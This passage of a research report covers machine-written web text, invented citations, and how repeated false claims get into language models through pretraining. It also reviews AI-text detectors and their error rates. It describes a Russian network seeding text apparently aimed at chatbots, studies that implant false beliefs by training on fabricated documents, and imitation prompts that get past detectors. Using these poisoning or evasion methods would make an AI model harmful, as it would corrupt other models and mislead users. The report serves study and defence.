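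The estimate of 24% is also less certain than its published margin of 22.9% to 24.4% suggests. No crawl after 2022 is known to be free of machine-written text, so a rise in flagged text could mean that there is more of it or that the detector has become worse at recognizing human writing, for instance because people now write more like chatbots. The team assumed that the detectors' error rates changed only once after the control period. In a small pilot, they let the false alarm rate drift, and the estimate fell to between 9% and 22%, depending on how much drift they allowed. They suspect that the pilot counted real growth as drift, and it did show an implausible decline in machine-written text late in the period. The best estimate for August 2026 is still about a quarter, but it depends on the assumption that the error rates changed only once.

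### What a corpus builder would collect

Machine-written text is most common on sites that few others link to. Visokay and colleagues estimate its share at 11.6% in the top tier, about 900 domains that include WordPress.org, the Internet Archive and the European Union, and at 27.5% in the lowest tier, which holds 90% of all domains. The two lowest tiers, largely small businesses, local organizations and personal sites, account for almost four-fifths of the growth since December 2021. The share is also higher on .com addresses (29.5%) than on .edu and .gov addresses (about 6%).

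A developer could avoid some machine-written text by keeping only the top tier of well-connected sites, but this would discard about 97% of eligible pages, and roughly one in nine of the remaining pages would still contain machine-written text. Russell and colleagues, whose audit Visokay and colleagues cite, found signs of AI use in about 9% of 186,000 articles that 1,500 American newspapers published in the summer of 2025. Most of these were in small local papers, which a Wikipedia editor might cite to support a sentence about a town or a bridge.

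Page counts may also understate how much text is machine-written. The estimated share is 30.2% for pages of at least 300 words and 15.2% for pages under 150 words, and long pages contribute more tokens to a corpus. But a flagged page may contain only a few edited paragraphs. The survey treats each page as a single unit, so its results don't show which effect is larger.

The share of machine-written text depends heavily on the date of the crawl. The growth rates imply a share of about 11% in January 2025, just after the last crawls used for Olmo 3 and CuraWeb. Both corpora also include older crawls, which contain less machine-written text or practically none. A developer who relied on crawls from 2026 would start with far more of it. All three surveys sampled pages before deduplication and quality filtering, so it is unclear how much would survive those steps.

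### Texts and claims

These surveys count texts that a model wrote or edited. They therefore include a hair salon's page that a chatbot polished, even if the salon supplied all the facts, and miss an article that a journalist wrote but that repeats a chatbot's wrong year for a bridge. No comparable count of claims that originated with models is known.

To check accuracy, Dolezal and colleagues had a language model extract up to five verifiable facts from each sampled page, and 50 people looked for evidence for or against them. Across months, the correlation between the amount of machine-written text and the share of refuted claims was slightly negative and not statistically significant, which doesn't support the idea that machine-written text is filling the web with errors.

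This is mildly reassuring, but the test was small. Each checker handled claims from five pages, so the study covered at most 250 pages over nearly three years, or about eight a month. It could easily have missed a moderate increase in errors. It also checked only whether each claim was accurate, so it couldn't show where the claim originated.

The study also found no significant drop in outbound links per page as machine-written text became more common. That means little by itself, since Wiki Education found that real sources often don't support the sentences that cite them. Machine-written pages were also about 33% more similar to one another in meaning than human-written pages were. This may be because many people ask chatbots similar questions and publish similar answers, or because machine-written pages cover a narrower range of subjects.

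### Invented references

To count model-originated claims directly, researchers would have to show that each claim is new and that a model produced it. For most facts, this is not feasible at scale. Academic references are the exception, since anyone can look up whether the cited work exists.

Retraction Watch, a website that covers problems in scientific publishing, reported how a librarian discovered one batch of nonexistent references. A clinician at an English hospital had asked the librarian, Jessica Waite, to find two articles cited in a paper in *Digestive Diseases and Sciences*. Waite found different articles where these should have been, checked the full list, and concluded that 12 of the paper's 14 references did not exist. The author said an early draft with AI-generated references had gone to the journal by mistake. The author eventually supplied a replacement list of 25 references,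 all of which appeared to be real, but said the article's content and claims would not change.

In May 2026 a much larger audit appeared. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from three repositories of preprints, which are papers posted before peer review (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN), and from a 10% sample of recent articles in PubMed Central, a collection of published biomedical research. The team checked the references in three steps:

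1. Software extracted each reference's title and searched for it in an index built from two scholarly databases, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. This matched 95.1% of references.
2. A language model picked out entries that probably weren't academic references, which the team excluded. That left 2.33% unmatched. The team then cleaned up badly extracted titles and searched again, which reduced the figure to 1.54%.
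3. The team looked up the rest in Google Scholar. They accepted a reference if the search returned a clear match, or consistent evidence that several papers had cited a work with that title.

Some references remain unmatched for innocent reasons, such as a garbled title or an obscure journal. In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) checked 2.2 million references from artificial intelligence and computer security conferences, and their software flagged 2,530 as suspicious. Sixteen people reviewed the flagged references over about a month and found that more than half were valid, 490 pointed to non-academic sources such as websites, and 603 were untraceable.

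Zhao and colleagues avoid judging individual references by treating the share of unmatched references before chatbots as the normal error rate and counting only the excess. In August 2025 the excess was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which specializes in social science and law. If the trends continued to the end of the year, these four collections would have gained 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025.

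The team reasonably calls this estimate conservative, because their matching compares only titles and tolerates errors in spelling and format, and the four collections contain only part of the scientific literature. However, the data end in August, so the annual figure is partly a projection.

The excess is strong evidence that models are responsible, though it doesn't prove that a model produced any single reference. The unmatched rate was stable until late 2022 and rose most steeply from mid-2024. Fields whose abstracts showed more signs of model writing also had more unmatched references, with a moderate correlation of 0.44. Most of the affected papers contained only a few among many real references, which makes them hard to spot. Of the unmatched references in 2,241 bioRxiv preprints, 85.3% remained in the journal versions.

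The rate of invented references can't simply be applied to dates, names or quotations, because models are unusually bad at producing references. Xu and colleagues asked 13 models for references and found that between 14% and 95% were invented, depending on the model. Chatbots get a far smaller share of ordinary facts wrong. Zhao and colleagues argue that science is close to a best case, because it has good databases and editors who are supposed to check, so journalism or government reports are probably worse. That may be true of how many errors survive checking.

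### When later papers cite the same invention

An invented reference becomes false confirmation only when other papers cite it too. Zhao and colleagues looked for this in Google Scholar, which creates an entry for a work when papers cite it, even if the work can't be found. They found that the share of references that match no real publication but already appear in other papers has risen steeply since 2024 in all four collections.

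This count is the closest either audit comes to measuring the full loop. However, two papers may contain the same invented reference because one copied the other or because both authors asked similar chatbots, and the count doesn't separate these cases. The audit's main estimate may also miss the most widely repeated inventions, because its third step accepts a title as real if several papers cite it.

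The copying of citation errors is well documented. Xu and colleagues found 16 papers that cited a well-known machine-learning paper, AugMix, under the same wrong title, and Google Scholar listed 220 citations of the wrong version. The error probably came from the "cite" button on OpenReview, a website that hosts conference submissions, rather than from a chatbot. In a survey by the same team, 41.5% of respondents admitted pasting reference entries into their papers without checking them, and 72.6% usually got their entries from Google Scholar's "cite" button, which also works for nonexistent papers once they have an entry there.

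The origin of other references is less clear. A 2024 security paper cites a 2018 article on malicious computer hardware that the team couldn't find, although Google Scholar shows a consistent group of researchers citing it. The volume and page numbers don't fit the journal. The team suspects it may be an internal or restricted paper, and the date makes a chatbot an unlikely origin. A chatbot may not have produced Williamson's phantom article either. Neither audit traces a particular reference from a chatbot into one paper and then into the papers that copied it.

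### Translation and deliberate seeding

In some small languages, machine output makes up much of the available text. Jacob Judah reported in MIT Technology Review in September 2025 that volunteers on four African-language Wikipedias estimated that 40% to 60% of their articles were uncorrected machine translations. When Kenneth Wehr took over the Greenlandic edition, he found that people who didn't speak the language had written almost all of it. One article listed Canada's population as 41. Wikipedia is often among the largest sources of text in such languages, so developers train translation systems on it. The systems learn its mistakes, and volunteers use the systems to write more articles. The survey by Visokay and colleagues can't measure this, because more than half of its non-English pages were in languages for which the team couldn't test the detector.

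The Pravda network consists of about 150 websites that republish claims from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin sources in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit that studies disinformation, estimated in 2025 that the network produced at least 3.6 million articles a year. Because the sites attract few human readers, the nonprofit suggested that the network might be meant to influence language models.

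How well this works is disputed. In early 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on false claims the network had spread, and they repeated the claims in about a third of their answers. Later that year, Alyukov and colleagues tested four chatbots for the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review. Only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to the network's sites, mostly on questions that few other sources covered. The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference. Chatbots can also find these pages through web search, so neither test measures how much of the material entered a pretraining corpus.

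Most of the claims on the network's 150 sites start with people, so a count of model-originated claims would exclude them. But the sites repeat a handful of sources, which can mislead a corpus builder as easily as model-originated claims can.

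## What a model learns from a repeated claim

During pretraining, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a text. The loss at that position is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually follows. The loss is zero when p is 1 and grows as p shrinks. Training software processes the corpus in batches and adjusts the model's parameters slightly to lower the loss on each batch. Each copy of a sentence pushes the parameters toward making that sentence more probable, so a sentence that remains in 200 documents after curation has this effect about 200 times as often as a sentence in one document.

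Suppose three pages take a bridge's opening year, 1932, from the city archive, and nine pages repeat a chatbot's 1934. If p is the probability the model gives to 1932, and the rest goes to 1934, the total loss on the year is

−3 log p − 9 log(1 − p)

This loss is lowest at p = 3/12, or 25%, the share of pages that say 1932. A model that fits the corpus as well as possible will therefore usually answer 1934. The earlier calculation on copies showed that the nine pages that say 1934 may be worth only one report as evidence, or none, but the loss has no term for where a page got its claim.

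Real models only approximate this. They have limited capacity, they forget, and they generalize from one fact to others, so training could conceivably favor a true claim over a more common false one.

### How often a model has to see a fact

*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) estimated how often facts appear in a pretraining corpus and compared those estimates with what the model could recall at six points in training. In every language studied, the model was more likely to recall frequent facts correctly. This relationship appeared early and grew stronger during training.

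Frequent facts might also be easier to learn for other reasons, so a better test is to invent facts and control how often each one appears. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) did this with models of 360 million parameters, which is small by current standards. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the invented facts rose steeply over the first 300 or so exposures and leveled off around 1,000. Going from ten pages to a hundred should therefore matter far more than going from 1,000 to 10,000. Claims about obscure subjects, such as a local bridge or a minor official, are in the steep part of the curve. Models have also learned the least about these subjects and are presumably most likely to fabricate claims about them.

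*LMEnt* (2025) tested a one-billion-parameter model every 20,000 training steps and found that it kept learning some facts and forgetting others throughout training. A claim that recurs across the corpus has more chances to be relearned.

A model can retain a trace of a fact that it no longer gives in its answers. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), researchers taught a model facts one after another by repeating statements of them. Some earlier facts disappeared completely from its answers, but sentences stating them kept about 69% of the log-probability gain from the original training. If the same holds for a false claim picked up from the web, a few more copies might be enough to make the model state it again, though the experiment didn't test that.

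### Scattered errors and identical errors

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested whether training favors correct answers when correct and incorrect ones are equally common. He trained transformers from scratch on 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one.

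The errors were random in one version of the corpus and coherent in the other, meaning that a single false rule produced the wrong solution to every problem of a given type. Krestnikov compared the probability of the correct solution with the combined probability of every wrong solution his error generator could have produced. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training text would give the correct solution a probability of 50%.

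| Parameters | Correct share, random errors | Correct share, coherent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% |
| 418 million | 56.8% | 50.2% |
| 3.08 billion | 56.6% | 49.3% |

The last two rows come from a newer architecture and a larger corpus, so the table isn't one continuous scaling curve. The smallest models spread probability over wrong solutions that never occurred in the corpus, even when Krestnikov trained them on correct solutions alone, so the low figures at the top don't show a preference for error.

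In models with at least 86 million parameters, correct solutions had a modest advantage over random errors but none over solutions that followed a coherent false rule, and adding parameters didn't help. When false-rule solutions outnumbered correct ones 60 to 40, the model gave the false solution the higher probability in 72% of pairs. At 80 to 20, it did so in 90% of pairs.

Errors that look varied can also lower the correct share if they follow a pattern the models can learn. In another test, one digit in the problem determined which of about ten wrong solutions appeared, and the correct share fell to between 43% and 45%. It isn't clear whether the models had moved toward the false system or were just less sure of the correct one, because the correct solution still beat the particular wrong one in the corpus.

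In one exception, a single false rule corrupted only the first multiplication in each problem, and the correct solution had 55.6% at 86 million parameters. So some consistent errors do fare worse than the correct solution, and Krestnikov can't explain what distinguishes them from the others.

An earlier version of the paper made stronger claims, including that models favor truth at every size and that they filter out false systems more strongly when those systems are more complicated. Krestnikov withdrew these claims. He had compared the correct answer with just one wrong answer, as is usual. If the errors take many forms, each gets only a small part of the probability, so the correct answer wins that comparison even if the model has no preference for truth.

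When wrong answers differ, they split the probability among themselves. This is a statistical artifact, but it protects chatbot users because a chatbot normally gives its most likely answer. Suppose four pages give the right year for a bridge and six pages each give a different wrong year. The right year then has a 40% share and each wrong year has 10%, so the right year is the most likely answer. If the six wrong pages instead all repeat one chatbot's mistake, that wrong year has 60% and becomes the most likely answer. Krestnikov's 86-million-parameter models solved 52.8% of problems after training with random errors and 35.5% after training with coherent ones, and he notes that this splitting may account for part of the gap.

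Applying these results to facts about the world is an inference. Correct solutions in mathematics could have an advantage because they follow rules that a model can learn from other problems. Nobody can calculate the year a bridge opened, so the true year may not have even the small advantage that correct solutions had over random errors. But the true year fits other records, such as the dates of the mayor's term, which a chatbot's mistake usually doesn't change.

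In his test closest to real facts, Krestnikov replaced names consistently in Wikipedia paragraphs, so that every "France" became "Japan". Models trained on an equal mix of original and altered paragraphs favored the original in 46% to 49% of pairs, which is about chance. But he altered related names too, so the test doesn't show whether a model would learn a single false year that other, true facts contradict.

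### Sources a model can see in the prompt

Several recent experiments put conflicting documents in a trained model's prompt and recorded which it followed. Because the experiments didn't train the model on these documents, the results are directly relevant to chatbots that search the web, but only indirectly to pretraining, where the model usually can't see who published a text.

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models pairs of tables about fictional people, buildings and organizations. The tables in each pair disagreed on one detail, and each named a fictional source. Most models favored governments over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals or social media users.

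When the table from a social media user appeared twice and the government's once, all 13 models favored the social media version, reversing the original preference for the government's. The average shift was about 34 percentage points if the two copies named different users and 30 points if they named the same user. But when both users' names appeared above a single table, the shift was only 6 points. So the shift came mostly from the repeated text and much less from the second source. Instructing the models to consider credibility and disregard repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the preference for the government's table.

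The same weakness appears when models judge whether a claim is true. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) gave four models false claims about invented people, along with either one report or identical reports from different invented outlets. In one condition, they added a note that all the reports were reprints of one wire story.

| Model | 1 report | 3 copies | 10 copies | 3 copies and note |
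|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 44% | 74% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 50% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 85% | 0% |

The percentages are the share of false claims each model accepted. Three copies had a large effect on the two smaller models, but ten copies had less, and it is unclear why. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted nearly every claim after one report. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with the note, but it also rejected true claims, so it was treating the note as a warning rather than counting the sources. Without the note, it accepted all of the false claims when three reports used different wording. This is worrying because people often reword a chatbot's claims when they pass them on.

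In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) tested whether 13 models trust reliable news sites more than unreliable ones. They asked the models questions with numerical answers, told them that a named news site gave a different number, and asked again. The models did little better than chance at moving further toward the numbers from more reliable sites. A site's popularity influenced them about twice as much as its reliability, though neither had much effect. Newer and larger models were better at moving toward numbers closer to the truth, but no better at favoring reliable sites.

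This is compatible with the findings of Schuster and colleagues. Their models had to distinguish a government agency from an anonymous account, a difference that is obvious from their names. Ashkinaze and colleagues used real news sites, whose names reveal much less about how carefully they check facts.

Models also sometimes repeat claims from sources they can identify as unreliable. *The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) tested models on questions about fictional government agencies, crimes and disasters when the only relevant document was unreliable, such as a piece of fan fiction, with instructions to ignore untrustworthy sources and say "I don't know" if necessary. Every model repeated the unreliable information more than 35% of the time, and most did so nearly always, even though all of them could rank the sources correctly when asked. Models that reason step by step before answering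 did better, especially when a reliable document was available too.

Most of the models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol on labelled reports, three from each of two sources. In all 744 cases where reports from the same source made independent errors, both models' answers matched the result of counting only the first report from each source. This avoids double counting but ignores useful evidence, because an extra report with independent errors still adds some information. Newer models can evidently discount repetition when labels show which reports share a source. Ordinary pretraining doesn't provide such labels, and whether adding them would help is a separate question.

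Models may also learn a claim more readily if another model invented it. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models adopt a wrong answer from outside more often if they already considered it likely. When a chatbot invents a claim, at least one model found it likely, and the next model, trained on much of the same text, probably will too.

### Training on fabricated documents

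Researchers have also changed what models learn by training them on false documents. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed study, tested 24 false claims. One was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F rather than 350°F. For each claim, a language model wrote about 40,000 supporting documents, including news articles, academic papers and textbook passages. The team mixed these with an equal number of ordinary web pages and trained Llama 3.3 70B, an existing chat model, on the mixture.

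The model applied the claims as well as repeating them. It used the wrong temperature when writing code for a smart oven and when estimating things that depend on how hot ovens run. The researchers then tried to get the model to reject the claims. They told it that it had just been trained on something false and should reason from first principles, and they had a second model argue with it over four turns. Most claims persisted, but some that contradicted basic science, such as a false law of gravity, did not. In a separate test with Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, longer reasoning made almost no difference.

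The researchers also searched a smaller model's internal activity for a pattern that would separate implanted falsehoods from true statements. They found one for most claims but not for the most plausible ones, which were mainly about recent events. So developers can't rely on a trained model to identify the false claims it has learned.

The team tried 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents, and the model typically began to favor the false version between 2,000 and 10,000. These figures don't carry over directly to pretraining, because half of the training documents were about a single claim, whereas 10,000 documents would be about 0.0003% of the web documents in Olmo 3's corpus. The documents about the claim also existed only to promote it, which few real pages do. For a fact that hardly any other page mentions, the few hundred exposures in the experiment with invented facts may be a better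 guide.

Real copies of a claim differ in how much they add to the original, and that affects what a model learns. Using 40,000 documents each time, Slocum and colleagues found that paraphrases of one text were enough to make the model give the false answer to direct questions, but that they needed many different kinds of documents to make it use the claim in related tasks. Circular sourcing can produce both, since some sites reword an article while others put the claim into a travel guide, a quiz or a school essay.

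The apparent credibility of the sources made almost no difference. The researchers rewrote the documents to name respected institutions, invented ones or none at all, and the model learned the claim about equally well in each case. Technical language helped the model learn it a little better on some tests. A false claim in a respected newspaper may still do more damage than one on an obscure blog, mainly because more people copy it.

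Plausibility mattered much more. Training was more successful the more probable the original model had rated the false version. Like the experiments on prompts, this suggests that a model-originated claim will be easier to implant than an arbitrary falsehood, though nobody has compared the two directly.

What happens when the corpus also contains the right answer? Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, continued the pretraining of four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on statements about 52 well-known facts. They varied the share of statements that were false:

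| False share of the statements | Answers that gave the false version |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | More than 55%, up to about 64% |

When 50% of the statements were false, the models gave the false version in fewer than half of their answers, probably because they had already learned the true one in pretraining. But familiarity didn't reliably protect a fact, since concrete, very common facts shifted more than specialized ones. Answers also tended to change suddenly after long stable periods, so a developer who checked a model halfway through training could miss the problem. When all the statements were false, the shift became visible after about 1,000 steps, or roughly 100,000 tokens.

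*Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) reports a similar effect with real misinformation from Facebook instead of these fabricated documents. The false relationships in the posts influenced the trained models' answers on the subject in general, without a trigger phrase in the question.

One result seems to count against the importance of repetition. Metales and colleagues also trained a small model on a simulated stream of news, in which each false claim appeared once and then in ten copies. The model absorbed 86% of the false claims about invented people when it trained on every copy and 83% when it trained on each claim only once, a difference within the margin of error.

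However, the model probably saw even a single report several times, because the training program took eight steps on every batch of news and later replayed earlier claims. No other source described the invented people, so the claims also had no competition. The result shows that one report can be enough for a model to learn a claim if it trains on that report repeatedly. It doesn't show what happens when nine copies of a wrong year compete with three correct pages, each seen once or a few times.

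### Why model collapse is a different problem

Model collapse is a better-known danger of training on machine-written text. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Nature, 2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues trained several generations of models on the output of earlier models and found that rare patterns disappeared. The paper drew wide attention to the idea that AI could ruin its own training data.

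*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists three kinds of error that build up as each generation of models adds its own errors to those it inherited. The first comes from finite samples. If something occurs in one document in 1,000, a sample of 1,000 documents will miss it about 37% of the time, and a model trained only on that sample can't pass it on. The second arises because a network can't represent every pattern exactly, and the third because training doesn't find the best version the network could represent.

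The early experiments often replaced the old data with model output in every generation, but web corpora usually grow, and older human text stays available. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) cites Gerstgrasser et al. and Kazdan et al., who show that replacing data and accumulating it can lead to very different results. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) describes a proof that avoiding collapse requires keeping a non-negligible share of real data.

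Researchers still dispute how much protection this gives. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarizes a theoretical result by Dohmatob and colleagues that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as it gets more data. It also cites Schaeffer and colleagues, who object that researchers use "model collapse" for several different failures and that many of the catastrophic scenarios assume unrealistic training conditions. For a developer who keeps a large archive of human text, the objection seems reasonable, and total collapse looks unlikely.

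Keeping human text in the corpus preserves the overall variety of language but doesn't stop circular sourcing from introducing individual false claims. A corpus could be 90% human-written and show no sign of collapse, yet the only opening year it contains for a bridge could be one that a chatbot made up and journalists repeated. One round of training on enough copies can implant a false claim, so the damage doesn't have to build up over generations.

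Collapse, which removes rare information, and circular sourcing, which makes an invented claim common, can reinforce each other. *SynthSentry* (2026) notes that models trained on their predecessors' output can remain fluent while their facts deteriorate. If the correct year appears on only three pages, it is rare enough that a model may lose it, and later models trained on that model's output would then have even less evidence to counter the nine wrong pages.

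## Detecting machine-written text, and what a detector cannot tell

A developer who wants to keep machine-written pages out of a corpus first has to recognize them. Most detectors either learn from labelled examples of human and machine writing or, without needing such examples, measure how predictable a text is to a language model. Visokay and colleagues used one of each kind, Open Pangram and Binoculars, in their survey of the web and measured how often each makes mistakes on ordinary web pages.

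### Learning from pairs of texts

Open Pangram is a language model that the company Pangram Labs retrained to estimate how heavily AI was involved in writing a text. Thai, Emi and colleagues (2025), in *EditLens*, developed the method, which has five steps:

1. They collected reviews, short stories, news articles and educational web pages that people had written before 2022.
2. They had three chatbots write a counterpart to each human text. Emi and Spero (2024), in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, had used such "synthetic mirrors" to train an earlier detector.
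3. They also had the chatbots edit the human texts, following 303 instructions that ranged from fixing mistakes to rewriting a passage more descriptively.
4. They scored how far each edited text had moved from its original, using numerical measures of similarity in meaning.
5. They trained a model to predict this score from the edited text alone, since a detector on the web never sees the original.

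Cutoffs convert the score into a label. In *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026), for example, a score below 0.16 counts as human, one above 0.63 as AI-generated, and anything in between as AI-edited. The same paper found wording habits that a classifier can detect. "Notably" appeared 27 times as often in AI-edited text as in human text, and "consequently" about 21 times as often.

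On the team's own test set, a version of the detector with 24 billion parameters distinguished human text from text with any AI involvement with 94% accuracy. Visokay and colleagues used a smaller, publicly downloadable version with 3 billion parameters. They found that it caught 89.9% of fully generated English text when the test included texts from the collection it had trained on, but only 72.5% when those texts were excluded.

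### Comparing actual and expected surprise

*Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) starts from the fact that language models tend to produce text that other language models predict well. If a model gives probability q to the token that comes next, that token's surprisal is −log q, the same quantity as the training loss. The average over a text is the log-perplexity, and a low value suggests that a machine wrote the text.

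On its own, this test fails when the prompt asks for something odd. Hans and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. A detector receives the answer without the request, and text about a capybara studying black holes is surprising whether a person or a model wrote it. The passage had a log-perplexity of 2.20, above the average for both human and machine text, so the test would attribute it to a person.

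Binoculars therefore divides the surprise by the amount a model would expect at the same points in the text:

B = log PPL / log X-PPL

log PPL = −(1/L) Σᵢ log qᵢ(xᵢ)

log X-PPL = −(1/L) Σᵢ Σᵥ pᵢ(v) log qᵢ(v)

Here L is the number of tokens in the text, xᵢ is the token at position i, and v runs over every token in the vocabulary. The probabilities pᵢ and qᵢ come from two closely related models, Falcon-7B and Falcon-7B-Instruct respectively, given the tokens before position i. The numerator is the average surprisal (negative log-probability) of the actual tokens under the second model. The denominator, called the cross-perplexity, is the average surprisal expected under the second model if the first model had chosen the next token at each position.

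Human texts score around 1, and Hans and colleagues classify anything below about 0.90 as machine-written. The capybara passage scored 0.73 because its surprise of 2.20, though high, was below the expected value of about 3.0 at those positions. The author's choices were therefore fairly predictable for an unusual subject.

The ratio measures whether a similar model could easily have produced the text, and models can also produce texts they have memorized. The US Constitution scored 0.76, and Binoculars classified three of eleven famous texts as machine-written. Hans and colleagues consider this undesirable when the aim is to clean a training corpus. Filtering with Binoculars could remove some of the most widely quoted primary documents.

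### Error rates on web pages

Visokay and colleagues set each detector's cutoff to wrongly flag 1% of the human-written texts in a benchmark, then measured its false positive rate on their web pages from before 2022.

| Human-written pages from before 2022 | Open Pangram | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|
| English only, all | 4.5% | 3.0% |
| .com | 5.2% | 3.0% |
| .org | 4.1% | 2.7% |
| .gov | 3.4% | 4.7% |
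| .edu | 2.2% | 4.9% |
| 500–900 characters | 3.7% | 6.9% |
| 900–1,800 characters | 2.2% | 3.4% |
| 1,800 characters or more | 5.9% | 1.3% |
| English and another language | 28.5% | 2.8% |

Both detectors had false-alarm rates on English web pages several times the team's 1% target. Open Pangram did worst on long pages and Binoculars on short ones. The false-alarm rate for pages in two languages was 28.5%, high enough for a filter to discard more than a quarter of the human-written ones. False alarms also clustered on particular sites, which suggests that Open Pangram was reacting to page templates as well as to prose.

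The team's sensitivity figures come from benchmark texts instead of the web.

| Text with AI involvement | Open Pangram | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|
| English, fully generated, mostly by models from around 2023 | 72.0% | 72.7% |
| English, written by people together with current models | 94.2% | 34.1% |
| Other languages, generated by models from around 2023 | 36.3% | 15.1% |

Visokay and colleagues didn't run Binoculars on non-English pages because its sensitivity outside English was only 0.151. Hans and colleagues had already noticed this weakness and suggested that a pair of models stronger in other languages might fix it. Visokay and colleagues tried a pair of Qwen models, which raised the sensitivity to 0.276 but performed poorly in English. The non-English texts can be detected, since Pangram's commercial detector, Pangram 4, caught 70.8% of them.

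Even in English, Binoculars may be less accurate than benchmarks suggest. When the team fitted their statistical model to the web pages, they estimated that Binoculars' sensitivity was roughly equal to its false positive rate, which would make a flag almost worthless as evidence. They couldn't check this directly because they had no web pages known to be machine-written. Binoculars may be out of date, since it still relies on Falcon models from 2023.

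The two detectors' false alarms on human pages were almost perfectly independent, and both flagged the same page only 0.3% of the time. A developer who removed English pages only when both detectors flagged them would therefore lose very little human text. The same rule would have caught about 58% of the fully generated texts in the English benchmark.

### What a filter would leave

Suppose a corpus has a million pages and 24% are machine-written, about the share that Visokay and colleagues estimate for August 2026. The corpus then has 240,000 machine-written pages and 760,000 human ones. A detector with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false positive rate removes 216,000 machine-written pages and 7,600 human pages, leaving 24,000 machine-written pages in the corpus. These rates and the others in the table are illustrative, although the second row resembles Open Pangram's results in English and the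 third uses Binoculars' sensitivity outside English.

| Assumed sensitivity | Assumed false positive rate | Machine pages removed | Human pages removed | Machine pages left | Machine share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 216,000 | 7,600 | 24,000 | 3.1% |
| 72% | 4.5% | 172,800 | 34,200 | 67,200 | 8.5% |
| 15.1% | 1% | 36,240 | 7,600 | 203,760 | 21.3% |

In the third case, the filter helps very little. The developer discards 7,600 human-written pages, and more than a fifth of the remaining corpus is still machine-written.

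The first filter would help against a claim that spreads mainly through machine-written pages. If 300 such pages repeat an invented date, it would leave about 30 on average, while a filter with a sensitivity of 15.1% would leave about 255. Going by the earlier experiment with invented facts, a reduction to 30 could matter a good deal.

Commercial detectors come closer to the first row. Pangram 4 flagged only 2 of 20,100 pages from before 2022, or about one in 10,000, which is not far from the company's claim of one mistake in 24,000 documents (The Decoder, 2026). But the listed price is $0.05 per 100 words. If the 3.15 billion web documents in Olmo 3's corpus averaged 500 words, checking them at that price would cost almost $800 million. A large developer would presumably negotiate a discount or train its own detector.

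The downloadable version is far cheaper to run. Visokay and colleagues processed about 30 texts a second with it. At that speed, the same corpus would take 3.3 years, or less if the developer divided the work among more machines. However, Pangram's *Model Card for editlens_Llama-3.2-3B* lists English as the model's only language, and the license doesn't allow commercial use.

Hans and colleagues mention filtering training data as a possible use of detectors, but they didn't train a model on a filtered corpus to see what difference the filtering made.

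### What happens when somebody rewrites the text

Most detector benchmarks contain text generated from simple prompts. In 2026, Epoch AI, a research organization, tested three commercial detectors on a harder case. It collected 495 pre-2022 passages by 99 writers and had Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro write new ones. For half of the new passages, the model got a short prompt. For the rest, it got five real passages by an author and instructions to imitate that author's style.

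| Detector | Human passages wrongly flagged | Plain AI text missed | Imitations missed | Scientific imitations missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 0% | 10% | 25% |
| GPTZero | 0% | 1% | 11% | 24% |
| Originality.ai | 4% | Under 1% | 18% | 29% |

Ordinary chatbot prose was still easy to recognize in mid-2026, but five examples were enough to hide some of it. The results were worst for scientific writing, where the audits described earlier found invented references. Epoch AI didn't test paraphrasing tools or manual editing.

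Detectors also disagree more on published text than these low error rates suggest. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), Russell and colleagues ran GPTZero on 1,000 articles that an earlier version of Pangram had classified. GPTZero classified as human 108 of the 500 articles that Pangram had labeled AI, and classified as AI 10 of the 500 that Pangram had labeled human. Without knowing who wrote the articles, one can't say which detector was right.

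*Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) notes that the model card for Pangram 4.1 excludes AI translations and reference sections from the detector's intended scope. Much of the text on the small-language Wikipedias described earlier therefore falls outside that scope.

People often confuse deciding whether a person or a machine wrote a text with attribution, which is naming the model that wrote it. Armstrong (2026) separated the two tasks in *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing*. He trained classifiers on passages about financial risk from seven models, then had another model rewrite the passages in four ways.

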